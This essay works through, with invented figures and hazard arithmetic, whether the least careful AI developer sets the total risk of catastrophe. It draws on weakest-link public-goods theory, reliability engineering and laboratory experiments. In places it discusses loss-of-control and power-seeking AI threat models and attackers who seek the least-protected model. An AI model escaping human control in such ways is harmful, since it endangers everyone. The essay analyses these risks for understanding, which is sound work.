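# When the riskiest AI developer accounts for most of the total risk of catastrophe

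## The claim that the least careful developer sets the total risk

A small number of companies build the most advanced artificial intelligence, and they differ in how careful they are. Some publish detailed plans for handling dangerous models and let outsiders test a model before release, while others publish no such plan. A catastrophe caused by any one of them would harm people far beyond its own customers, so people who study AI risk have to consider the whole group. A common shortcut is to say that the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone, as the weakest link sets the strength of a chain.

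A current form of the claim appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary rules by which the maker of the Claude models handles catastrophic risk. If one developer paused to add safety measures while others pressed on without them, Anthropic argues there, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". By Anthropic's own account this situation has not yet arisen, and the sentence concerns the speed of development as much as the danger. The policy also makes a more modest statement, that the overall level of risk depends on several developers and not on one, which few people would dispute. The slogan is bolder, and people can mean at least three things by it:

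1. Equality: the total risk equals the riskiest developer's risk.
2. Majority: the riskiest developer accounts for most of the total risk.
3. Imitation: other developers relax their safeguards to match the least careful one.

We can check whether equality or majority holds if we have an estimate of each developer's risk and a rule for combining the estimates. Imitation is a claim about how companies behave, so calculation can't settle it.

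If the total risk equals the risk from the riskiest developer, some odd consequences follow. A developer in the middle of the field could double its safety staff or dismiss them all without changing the total, unless it became the riskiest. A new company could enter the field without adding risk, as long as it was no riskier than the riskiest company already there. This equality may hold for some kinds of failure but plainly does not for others, depending on how the failures of different companies combine.

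The claim that the riskiest developer accounts for most of the total risk is weaker than the claim that the total equals that developer's risk, since it lets the other developers matter somewhat. But neither claim implies the other. If two developers have exactly the same risk and the total equals that risk, neither accounts for most of the total. And if one developer contributes a little over half of the danger and a handful of smaller ones contribute the rest, the total is well above the largest developer's own risk. So "nearly all of the risk is the worst company's" does not follow from "the total is no bigger than the worst company's risk".

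The slogan also treats the least careful developer and the riskiest developer as the same company, though they may be different. The least careful developer takes the fewest precautions, while the riskiest has the highest probability of causing the catastrophe over the period considered, whatever the reason. A careless company with a weak model may be unable to cause a catastrophe at all, but a fairly careful company with the strongest model in the world might cause one. The arithmetic applies to the riskiest developer, which can't always be identified by ranking companies by their precautions.

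There is some evidence on both sides about whether AI companies imitate each other's responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but holds that a "Race to the Top" is a powerful way to counteract it. Amodei says the pressure comes mainly through recruitment, and to some extent from customers and the press. New employees tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and Amodei reports that after a few such conversations those companies take much more interest in the practice. This is testimony from the head of one of the competing companies, and Amodei gives no figures for how often it works.

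The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, offers evidence of movement in the other direction. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared a danger threshold, and some of them cite what their competitors do. That looks like imitation, at least in what companies promise. But the companies have not all sunk to the lowest standard, since their grades still differ widely. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic came first with 2.66 and the French company Mistral last with 0.33. Part of this gap may reflect how much each company discloses, because the Institute relies mainly on what companies choose to publish.

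If five developers were equally capable and the other four fully imitated the least careful one, they would all carry about the same risk, and no single developer would account for most of the total. The least careful company might still deserve much of the blame if it started the decline in standards, because it would have raised the other four companies' risks as well as its own. A calculation that takes each developer's risk as given would not include this influence, because imitation changes the risks before the calculation begins.

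### Catastrophe, hazard and probability

Checking equality or majority requires a number for each developer, and the number needs an event and a period.

The event is a catastrophe, which different authors define more or less broadly. Anthropic uses the word for the most severe harms that advanced AI could do, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economics paper on how to slow AI development safely, considers a narrower event, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The choice of definition can change which developer is the riskiest. The company with the most capable model may be the riskiest for loss of control, while the company whose safeguards are easiest to get around may be the riskiest for a biological attack by a customer. The arithmetic works with either definition,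 as long as the same one applies to every developer and a single occurrence counts as the catastrophe.

The period matters just as much. A company with a 5% risk over one month is much more dangerous than one with a 5% risk over ten years, so a 5% estimate is ambiguous without a period. Comparing developers also requires using the same period for all of them.

To move between periods of different length, Gan borrows a tool from models of environmental catastrophe. The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, written H, and the probability of a catastrophe within the period is

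1 − e^(−H),

where e is the constant 2.718… that appears wherever something grows or shrinks in proportion to itself. The formula comes from cutting the period into a large number n of short slices. If the hazard is steady, each slice carries a risk of about H/n, so the chance of getting through one slice safely is about 1 − H/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − H/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices become shorter, that product approaches e^(−H). This is the chance of survival, and whatever remains is the chance of catastrophe.

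If the hazard is 1% a month for a year, the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The chance of survival is e^(−0.12), or about 0.887, so the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. Adding the monthly hazards would give 12%, which is slightly too high because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

The hazard can change over time, and may well rise as models become more capable. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards, regardless of their order, so a year with six months at 0.01 and six at 0.02 has a cumulative hazard of 0.18.

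Cumulative hazard and probability are nearly equal when risk is low, so confusing them does little harm, but they differ widely when risk is high. Gan discusses an example from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, in which the chance of losing control is 75% if the final stretch of AI progress goes at full speed. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Doubling the hazard would raise the probability to about 94%, not 150%. Because cumulative hazard has no upper limit and probability cannot exceed 100%, it is safer to add hazards and convert the total to a probability at the end.

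According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has proposed a cap on the existential risk that each frontier company may run, giving 1% a month as an example, with outside assessors judging the risk. A company that stayed exactly at this cap for a year would have an 11% chance of causing the catastrophe. Because the cap applies to each company separately, the total risk also depends on how many companies there are and how their risks combine.

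Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from thousands of pumps that have failed, but no AI catastrophe of this kind has happened yet, so all such hazard rates are judgments. Gan's scenario rests on the AI Futures Project's opinions rather than on measurements, and its precise-looking results are only as reliable as those opinions.

### How many frontier developers there are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. In late 2026 there are between five and about a dozen, depending almost entirely on how the term is defined.

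The shortest list has five names: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which other lists call xAI. It comes from *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), in which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates how much computing power the largest developers use. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that executives from six companies, the same five plus NVIDIA, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement of September 29, 2026. No Chinese or European company signed it. NVIDIA is best known for selling chips to the other five, but it also trains large models.

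The Future of Life Institute counts nine companies. It starts from those that have released the most capable models, or did so in the past and still invest heavily in new ones, and it requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. These criteria add Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France. DeepSeek had none of the ten most capable models when the Institute made its selection in April 2026, but it kept its place because of its continued investment. It has since released a newer model.

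Counting by computing power includes even more developers. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above this threshold, from twelve developers. These include the Saudi oil company Aramco and the start-up Inflection, which few people would put at the frontier today. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, although Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also meet the threshold. The threshold is fixed while computers get faster, so regulators must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time, as Epoch AI points out elsewhere.

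Leaving out the riskiest developer is the worst counting mistake when working out who sets the total risk. The White House list omits DeepSeek and Mistral, which received two of the Institute's three failing grades for safety. A count that looks only at released models can also miss a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it for internal use. Adding a company that poses almost no risk hardly changes the total under most ways of combining risks, so it is usually better to count too many developers than too few.

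### Two invented industries

Estimates for real companies are scarce and open to dispute, which makes it hard to tell whether a surprising total comes from the estimates or from the method of combining them. The two examples below therefore use invented numbers. Each describes an industry with five developers, as many as the shortest of the real lists. Each figure is the probability that a developer would cause the catastrophe if no other developer had already done so, and all the figures cover the same period.

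| Developer | Outlier industry | Even industry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 8% |
| B | 1% | 5% |
| C | 1% | 5% |
| D | 1% | 5% |
| E | 1% | 5% |

In the outlier industry, developer A is twenty times as risky as any of its competitors. In the even industry, developer A is still the riskiest, but only by a small margin.

If the least careful developer sets the total risk, the outlier industry must be more dangerous than the even one, because its riskiest developer has a risk of 20% rather than 8%. But each of the other four developers is five times as risky in the even industry, so the outlier industry may not be the more dangerous of the two.

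## Choosing a rule for combining developers' risks

Which of the two industries is more dangerous depends on how one developer's failure combines with another's. Economists have a similar problem with public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped pay for them. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the outcome sometimes depends on only the smallest contribution or only the largest.

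### Dikes and city walls

Hirshleifer's main example was an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, recounts how each inhabitant builds a dike along part of the coast. The sea floods the whole island once it rises above the lowest dike, so the lowest dike determines everyone's protection. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the amount everyone gets.

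Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same distinction to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. Varian illustrates it with the defence of a city:

- Total effort: the city has one wall, whose strength depends on the sum of the builders' work.
- Weakest link: the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as the lowest point.
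- Best shot: the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

These rules are about effort or safety, so they must be converted before they apply to risk. If a developer's risk is p, its safety is 1 − p, so the developer with the lowest safety has the highest risk. The weakest-link rule therefore makes the total risk equal to the highest individual risk, which is the equality reading of the slogan. Under this rule, the total risk is 20% in the outlier industry and 8% in the even industry.

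The best-shot rule makes the total risk equal to the lowest individual risk, or 1% and 5%. It might suit a danger that one careful developer could avert for everyone, such as by designing a vaccine against an engineered virus and giving it away. But one company's vaccine would not stop another company from losing control of its model, so best shot is a poor general rule for AI.

### Why a missile can be less reliable than its worst part

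The comparison with a chain can lead to the mistaken assumption that a system is as reliable as its least reliable part. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten German V-1 missiles of the Second World War all failed, either exploding on the launch pad or falling short into the English Channel, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The engineers had made this assumption about the missile, according to a textbook page on the website Technocrazed. When it proved too optimistic, they tried the average reliability of all the parts, which was even further off.

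Høyland and Rausand credit the mathematician Robert Lusser with finding the right answer. If a machine needs every part to work, and the parts fail independently, the chance that the machine works is the product of the chances that each part works. Other accounts differ on the details. NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, credits the underlying idea to Erich Pieruschka. Lecture slides in Monash University's *Reliability PHA* place the discovery in the testing of the V-2 and describe the product law as the replacement for a "dysfunctional" weak-link model.

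The weakest-link rule and the product law can give very different results. If a machine has 100 parts and each has a 99% chance of working, the weakest-link rule gives the whole machine a 99% chance of working, while the product law gives it a chance of 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The smallest value works for the island and not for the missile because a single event tests all the island's dikes together. Suppose the sea has a 20% chance of rising above two metres and a 1% chance of rising above five metres, and the island has one two-metre dike and four five-metre dikes. The island floods with probability 20%, because any sea high enough to pass the tall dikes has already passed the low one. A chain under a steady pull works the same way, since every link bears the same load.

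Now suppose each dike fails because of its own hidden faults, still with a probability of 20% for the low dike and 1% for each tall one. A tall dike can burst while the low one holds, so the island stays dry only if all five hold. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 76.8%, so the island floods with probability 23.2%.

Engineers call a system that needs every part to work a series system. If the parts fail independently, the system's chance of surviving is the product of the parts' chances of surviving. This product law is equivalent to adding hazards, because multiplying e^(−H₁) by e^(−H₂) gives e^(−(H₁ + H₂)). *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a US Army Corps of Engineers technical letter, states that the failure rate of a series system is the sum of its parts' failure rates. The summed-hazard rule applies this to AI developers. It assumes that any one developer's failure is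 enough to cause the catastrophe and that the failures are independent.

### The two industries compared

The invented island with one low dike has the same risks as the outlier industry. For the even industry, the chance that no developer causes the catastrophe is 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 74.9%. The two rules rank the industries in opposite orders (all the figures are illustrations):

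| Rule | Outlier industry | Even industry |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 20% | 8% |
| Summed hazard | 23.2% | 25.1% |

Under the weakest-link rule, the outlier industry is two and a half times as dangerous as the even one. When hazards add, the even industry is slightly more dangerous, although its riskiest developer is much safer than the outlier industry's. Developers B to E add about 3 percentage points to A's risk in the outlier industry and about 17 in the even one. Using the riskiest developer's risk as an estimate of the total would therefore be nearly right for the outlier industry but too low by a factor of three for the even one.

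The reversal is narrow, because the two industries would tie if developer A's risk in the outlier industry were 22% instead of 20%. Nobody can estimate a real AI developer's risk that precisely, so it is safer to conclude that the industries are about equally dangerous when hazards add, even though their riskiest developers have very different risks.

The rules also give different results when a new developer enters. If a sixth developer with a risk of 5% joined the even industry, the total would stay at 8% under the weakest-link rule but rise from 25.1% to 28.8% under the summed-hazard rule.

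Adding hazards resembles Varian's total effort in that a cut in one developer's hazard can offset an equal rise in another's. But no developer can reduce its hazard below zero, which limits how much careful developers can compensate for careless ones. If B, C, D and E eliminated their risks, the outlier industry would still have a 20% risk.

### Misuse by an attacker who can choose a model

Deliberate misuse comes closest to a true weakest-link problem. Someone who wants an AI model's help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it. If several models are capable enough, a well-informed attacker will use the one with the weakest safeguards, so the safeguards on the others will make no difference.

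To see how far this goes, treat the figures for the two industries as the chance that an attack would succeed with each developer's model. The total then depends on what the attacker knows and how persistent the attacker is:

| What the attacker does | Outlier industry | Even industry |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the least protected model | 20% | 8% |
| Picks one model at random | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Tries all five, with an independent chance each time | 23.2% | 25.1% |

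An attacker who picks a model at random faces the average level of protection, so the even industry is again more dangerous. If the attacker tries every model, they get five chances, and the product law applies again. Those chances would probably not be independent, because someone without laboratory skills may fail whichever model gives the advice. Trying more models would then help less than the table suggests, and the total would lie somewhere between the highest individual risk and the figure for independent attempts.

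An attacker's choice of model can also fall between perfect and random. Hirshleifer describes a family of rules that rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give the smallest the most weight. The same idea suits an attacker who usually finds the least protected model. If the attacker has an 80% chance of using developer A's model and a 5% chance of using each of the others, the total is 16.2% in the outlier industry and 7.4% in the even one. These totals are fairly close to those under a weakest-link rule, even though the attacker chooses wrong a fifth of the time.

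Even with many attackers, the total risk can come entirely from the least protected model. If ten people independently try that model and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%, and all of that risk comes from one developer. If that developer improved its safeguards, the attackers would move to the next weakest model, so the total would fall only to the second-highest risk.

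People in experiments tend to concentrate their attacks, though not necessarily on a known weak spot. In Kovenock's *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, an attacker and a defender compete over a set of targets, and the attacker needs to win only one. When the side that spent more on a target was certain to win it, attackers went for a single random target more than 80% of the time. When spending more only improved the odds, they did so almost 45% of the time, although theory predicted that they would spread their spending equally across the targets. Choosing at random makes sense against a defender who could reinforce any target that looked likely. Someone trying to misuse AI may have less need to guess, because they can often test a model's safeguards before relying on it.

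An attacker may also give up. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker does so when the defender's cost of effort is lower than the attacker's, relative to what each has at stake. The defender then does just enough to deter the attacker. If the attacker's relative cost is lower, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and the attacker keeps trying. So strong safeguards can deter an attack on one company, but an attacker who can choose among several needs only one that is worth attacking.

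Brooks objects to the island example itself, because an owner who wants more protection than the neighbours provide can build a dike all the way round their own land. If two people each own half of a square island, a dike round one half is as long as three sides of the square, compared with two for the coast alone. The owner pays 50% more and stays dry whatever the neighbour does. A government might similarly protect its country against biological attacks by stockpiling vaccines or screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whichever AI model an attacker used. The weakest-link rule would then overstate how much that country's safety depended on the least protected model. A country could not protect itself this way from an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which would reach every country.

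### Accidents and loss of control

Nobody chooses where an accident happens. A developer might lose control of a model because its own training went wrong or its staff missed a warning sign. Careful work at another company would not prevent that, and the other company could still have an accident of its own. If a loss of control at any one developer would be enough to cause the catastrophe, the hazards add, so a developer with a 5% risk raises the total risk even when a competitor has a 20% risk.

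This conclusion relies on the series model's two assumptions, that the parts fail independently and that the first failure brings down the system. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, states both. Both assumptions could be wrong for AI developers.

The developers' risks would not be independent if several developers used the same flawed method, or if a near-disaster at one company frightened the others into taking more care. If only the first developer to reach a dangerous capability matters, the total risk is instead a weighted average of the developers' risks.

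The assumption that one failure is enough could be wrong if other developers' AI systems could contain a single runaway system. NIST describes systems with spare parts that keep working as long as a minimum number of parts do. Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe happens only if at least two of the five developers lose control. With independent failures, the risk would be about 0.8% in the outlier industry and 2.8% in the even one. The even industry would be more than three times as dangerous because a second failure is much more likely when several developers have substantial risks. Nobody has shown that such containment would work, so relying on these low totals would be rash.

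Some dangers involve both misuse and accidents. A spy who wants to steal a frontier model can look for the company with the worst security, so the theft follows the weakest-link rule. The thief may then cause an accident with the stolen model.

A full estimate therefore needs both rules. The analyst can take the highest risk for misuse, add the hazards for accidents, and combine the two results. If every developer in the invented industries had the same risk of misuse as of an accident, and the two risks were independent, the total would be 38.5% in the outlier industry and 31.1% in the even one. The outlier industry would again be more dangerous, because its higher misuse risk outweighs the small difference in accident risk.

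### How people behave when the smallest contribution counts

The rule can also affect how careful people are, which is relevant to the claim that AI companies relax their safeguards to match the least careful company. In Varian's weakest-link model, any effort beyond the other party's is wasted, so two parties can settle at any common level of effort from zero up to the level preferred by the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio.

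With total effort, the temptation is instead to free ride. In Varian's model, the party with the highest benefit relative to cost does all the work, and the others enjoy the result without contributing. The slogan that only the worst safeguards count might even be self-fulfilling, because a company convinced by it has less reason to improve its own.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in the laboratory. They expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. Their results strongly confirmed this when players moved one after another. When players chose at the same time by sealed bid, they made only partial progress towards the ideal outcome.

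Such cooperation seems to depend on small groups. Gillet and Van Vugt report that people do well in weakest-link games with two or three players, but that contributions usually fall to the minimum in larger groups. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, point out that experiments have not supported Hirshleifer's suggestion that people would all settle on the same contribution level, and on the best one available.

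*One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024; first a 2021 working paper titled *All It Takes Is One*) made a more direct comparison. It put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token a student contributed earned a small return for the whole group, but the student's own share of that return was worth less than the token. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15.

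Under the weakest-link rule each of the ten members had to reach the threshold, while under summation only the group's total counted. Some groups knew the threshold exactly, and others knew only the range within which the computer would draw it. Before contributing, the students told each other how much they intended to give, but nothing bound them to keep these pledges. The groups' average chances of reaching the threshold were:

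| Threshold per person | Weakest link | Summation |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 15 tokens | 90% | 60% |
| Between 14 and 16 tokens | 46% | 74% |
| Between 10 and 20 tokens | 15% | 50% |

When everyone knew the threshold, the weakest-link rule almost eliminated free riding. The lowest contribution was 10 tokens, and 99% of the students gave at least 15. Under the summation rule, 3% gave nothing and 14% gave fewer than 15, knowing that others could make up some of the difference. But if one member gave nothing, the other nine had to give an average of 16.7 tokens each, and if three gave nothing, the group could not succeed.

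Uncertainty about the threshold reduced the chance of success far more under the weakest-link rule. With the widest range, it fell from 90% to 15%, although average contributions hardly changed. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because a group whose members all gave 15 tokens would now have had only a 55% chance of success. The rest came from a few low contributors whom nobody else could make up for; 5% of the students gave nothing and 17% gave fewer than 15 tokens. Under summation, the differences between known and uncertain thresholds were small enough to be due to chance.

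The product law applies even here. If each person has a 5% chance of giving nothing, a group of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one person who does. In the experiment, four groups in ten were certain to fail because somebody gave less than the lowest possible threshold. In Varian's model, when people's costs of effort vary, adding more people makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone whose cost is very high. More AI developers could raise the risk of misuse in the same way, even though an attacker needs only one of their models.

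Making pledges helped groups reach the known threshold. The share that reached it rose from 30% in an earlier round without pledges to 90% with them in the weakest-link groups, and from 30% to 60% under summation. With the known threshold, 77% of students in the weakest-link groups gave exactly what they had promised, compared with 52% under summation.

These results come from only eight or ten groups for each version of the game, and some results conflict with earlier work. In experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, uncertainty cut the success rate under summation from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of how well people kept their word, since people in one of the earlier experiments contributed only about half of what they had pledged. AI companies resemble the groups with an uncertain threshold, because nobody knows how much protection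 is enough, and several companies have already weakened their pledges to pause. They also have more to gain from breaking a promise, since a company that spends less on safety may overtake its competitors, whereas a student who contributed nothing saved at most €6.

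## Calculating the total and the riskiest developer's share

The summed-hazard rule assumes that one developer's failure is enough to cause the catastrophe, and the course programme AI Safety Fundamentals argues that it may well be. If a single organisation deployed a highly capable AI system with unintended goals, humanity could permanently lose control of its future, even if the organisation meant well. But the programme also describes a slower route, in which many businesses deploy less capable systems with unintended goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) also considers harm that many uncoordinated systems cause together. Adding developers' hazards doesn't suit that kind of catastrophe, because no developer would cause it alone.

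The rule also assumes independence, which is more doubtful, but the independent case is still the place to start because it requires only one probability for each developer.

### From five estimates to one total

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Convert each developer's probability p to a cumulative hazard, h = −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm.
2. Add the hazards to get the total hazard H.
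3. Convert the total back to a probability, 1 − e^(−H).
4. Divide the riskiest developer's hazard by H to get its hazard share.

Step 1 reverses the formula in step 3. A probability of 1% becomes a hazard of 0.01005, one of 20% becomes 0.223 and one of 90% becomes 2.30. For the two invented industries, the steps give these results (all the figures are illustrations):

| | Outlier industry | Even industry |
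|---|---|---|
| Developer A's hazard | 0.223 | 0.083 |
| Hazard of each other developer | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| Hazard of B, C, D and E together | 0.040 | 0.205 |
| Total hazard | 0.263 | 0.289 |
| Total risk | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Developer A's hazard share | 85% | 29% |

If the slogan means that the riskiest developer accounts for more than half of the total risk, it is true of the industry with an outlier but not of the industry where risk is spread evenly.

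Multiplying the chances of survival and subtracting the result from 1 gives the total risk without logarithms. The logarithms are needed for the share, because shares make sense only for quantities that add up to the whole, and probabilities don't. The five probabilities in the outlier industry add up to 24%, while the true total is 23.2%. Dividing 20% by 24% would give developer A a share of 83%, which is close enough here, but this method is very inaccurate when risks are high.

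If the developers' hazards stay in the same proportion throughout the period, A's share of the total hazard is the chance that A was the cause, given that a catastrophe happened. In the outlier industry, A causes the catastrophe in about 19.6% of all cases and another developer in about 3.5%. A's figure is slightly below 20% because another developer sometimes causes a catastrophe first.

### The gap between the total and the largest risk

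The equality reading needs a different comparison, between the total risk and the riskiest developer's own risk. Write p_max for the riskiest developer's probability and q for the chance that at least one of the others fails. Nothing goes wrong only if the riskiest developer and all the others avoid failure, which has probability (1 − p_max)(1 − q). The total risk is therefore

1 − (1 − p_max)(1 − q) = p_max + (1 − p_max)q,

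and the gap between the total and the largest risk is (1 − p_max)q. The other developers can make a difference only in cases where the riskiest one has not failed, so their combined risk counts only for that fraction of cases.

In the outlier industry, q is 3.9% and the gap is about four-fifths of that, or 3.2 percentage points. In the even industry, q is 18.5% and the gap is about 92% of that, or 17.1 points.

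Whether a gap is small depends on what it is compared with. Someone might accept p_max as an estimate of the total if the total were no more than a tenth higher. Dividing the gap by p_max shows that this requires

q ≤ 0.1 × p_max/(1 − p_max).

If the riskiest developer's risk is 20%, the others may have a combined risk of at most 2.5%. The outlier industry just misses this standard, because its total risk is 16% higher than A's. If the riskiest developer's risk is 8%, the limit is less than 0.9%, and the combined risk of the other developers in the even industry is more than 20 times that limit.

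### How far ahead the riskiest developer must be

Because q combines the risk from all the other developers, the riskiest developer's hazard has to be much larger than the sum of theirs, not just much larger than each one. If developer A, at 20%, had thirty competitors instead of four, each at 1%, it would still be twenty times as risky as any of them, but the total risk would be 41%, about double A's own, and A's hazard share would be only 43%.

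The same condition applies to mobile phone networks. A phone needs the signal from one base station, and the signals from all the others interfere with it. Reception depends on the strongest signal divided by the sum of the rest. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) studies this ratio. In a crowded city, the signal from a nearby base station can be much stronger than any other and still be hard to receive, because the other signals add up.

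For a hazard share of s, the riskiest developer's hazard must be s/(1 − s) times the sum of the others' hazards. A majority therefore requires a hazard larger than all the others combined, and a 90% share requires one nine times as large as all the others combined. If the competitors are all equally risky, the riskiest developer needs the following multiple of each competitor's hazard:

| Hazard share | Five developers | Ten developers |
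|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 9 |
| 75% | 12 | 27 |
| 90% | 36 | 81 |
| 99% | 396 | 891 |

In the outlier industry, developer A has 22 times the hazard of each competitor, which gives it well over half of the total but less than 90%. In the even industry, A has only 1.6 times the hazard of each competitor and would need four times to account for half of the total.

These multiples apply to hazards, so they have to be converted to find the probability that the riskiest developer would need. For a 90% share, the results are:

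| Risk of each competitor | Five developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| 1% | 30% | 56% |
| 5% | 84% | 98% |

A developer with a risk of 3.5% could hold 90% of the hazard if its four competitors were extremely safe. With nine competitors at 5% each, the riskiest developer would have to be almost certain to cause the catastrophe to hold that share. Anyone who claims that one developer accounts for nearly all of the hazard is therefore also claiming that the others together are very safe, and needs evidence about them too.

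The number of safer developers whose combined risk equals that of one dangerous developer is the dangerous developer's hazard divided by a safer developer's hazard. For risks of 20% and 1%, that is 0.223/0.01005, or about 22. Dividing the probabilities would give 20, and the error grows quickly as the larger risk rises. Matching one developer at 50% takes 69 developers at 1%, and matching one at 90% takes 229, whereas dividing the probabilities would give 50 and 90.

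There are fewer than 22 frontier developers on any of the usual counts, so the combined risk from developers at 1% each would not match the risk from one at 20%. But the number needed to match it falls fast if the safer developers' risk is slightly higher. In a field of twelve, eleven developers at 2% each would match the one at 20%. At 5% each, it takes between four and five. The two invented industries have such similar totals because the four safer developers in the even industry are together nearly as dangerous as developer A in the outlier industry.

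### How very high risks hide the other developers

All these examples have fairly low totals. When risks are high, the riskiest developer's risk can be close to the total even when the other developers are also very dangerous.

Suppose developer A has a risk of 90% and four others have risks of 30% each. The total is 1 − 0.1 × 0.7⁴, or 97.6%. Using A's risk as an estimate of the total would understate it by less than 8 percentage points. The other four still matter, though, because their combined risk would be 76% if A closed down.

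Although the other developers together have a 76% chance of causing a catastrophe, they add only 7.6 percentage points to the total. Their risk raises the total only in the one case in ten where A avoids failure, because in the other nine A would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

Developer A accounts for most of the risk when shares are calculated from hazards. A's hazard is 2.30 and the other four developers' hazards total 1.43, so A's share is about 62%. If the hazards stay in proportion, A causes the catastrophe in about 60% of all cases and another developer causes it in 37%. Dividing A's probability by the sum of all five probabilities would instead give 90/210, or 43%, and wrongly suggest that A accounts for less than half of the risk.

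A longer period can have the same effect without any change in how developers behave. Suppose the risks in the even industry apply to one year, and each developer's hazard then stays the same from year to year:

| Period | A's risk | Total risk | A's risk as a percentage of the total | A's hazard share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | 25.1% | 32% | 29% |
| 10 years | 57% | 94.4% | 60% | 29% |
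| 30 years | 92% | 99.98% | 92% | 29% |

Over thirty years, the risk from each of the other developers rises to 79%, so the total is close to the risk from any one developer, including the riskiest. The riskiest developer's hazard share stays at 29% because a longer period multiplies every hazard by the same number.

Testing whether the total is close to the largest risk is therefore different from testing whether the riskiest developer has most of the hazard. If a developer has 85% of the hazard, its own probability of causing a catastrophe is at least 85% of the total probability, because the curve that converts hazard to probability flattens as hazard rises. The same holds for other shares. But the largest risk can be close to the total without the riskiest developer having an equally high share of the hazard, as the thirty-year example shows.

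The hazard share is the better measure for explaining where the danger comes from, though a forecast of whether a catastrophe will happen may only need to consider how close the riskiest developer's probability is to the total. The difference has some practical importance because some forecasts of AI risk are high, and a high probability for one developer can hide a good deal of danger from others. In the AI Futures Project's example, the chance of losing control is 75%. Adding four more developers at 10% each would raise the total only to about 84%, although those four together would have a risk of 34%.

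### What happens as developers multiply

The number of developers may grow. Carlsmith expects that once some developers can build AI systems capable of seeking power, more and more will be able to, unless people actively prevent it. Even if most are careful, some may be overconfident about their systems or more willing to take risks, and others may face weaker regulation. Earlier language models spread quickly. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, researchers at Huawei released a model of comparable size, according to AI Safety Fundamentals, and within roughly another six months about six developers had such models. Some researchers judged the Chinese models to be much weaker despite their size.

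Under the summed-hazard rule, a new developer can only add to the total, but it can raise or lower the riskiest developer's share. If eighteen more developers at 1% joined the outlier industry, the total would rise to 36% and A's hazard share would fall from 85% to about half. If the newcomer were instead a single developer far more dangerous than A, it would account for most of the hazard.

Which of these is more likely depends on how unequal developers' hazards tend to be. Probability theorists have studied a simplified version of the problem, in which each hazard is an independent random draw from the same distribution. The answer then depends mainly on how quickly very large values become rare in the distribution's tail.

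A moderate tail is one where they become rare quickly. In the exponential distribution, for example, each extra unit of hazard makes a value rarer by the same factor. The developers' shares then behave like the lengths of the pieces when someone breaks a stick at random points, a problem that Holst (1980), in *On the Lengths of the Pieces of a Stick Broken at Random*, analyses using properties of the exponential distribution. With n developers, the average size of the largest share is

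(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/n.

The riskiest developer's average share is 46% with five developers, 29% with ten, 5% with a hundred and less than 1% with a thousand. The share shrinks because the largest hazard grows much more slowly than the total. Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2014), in *Statistics of the longest interval in renewal processes*, give the average of the largest of n draws as about ln n + 0.577 when the mean draw is 1, while the total averages n.

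Even with this moderate tail, the riskiest of five developers has nearly half the hazard on average. The even industry, where developer A has 29%, is more equal than five random draws would usually be.

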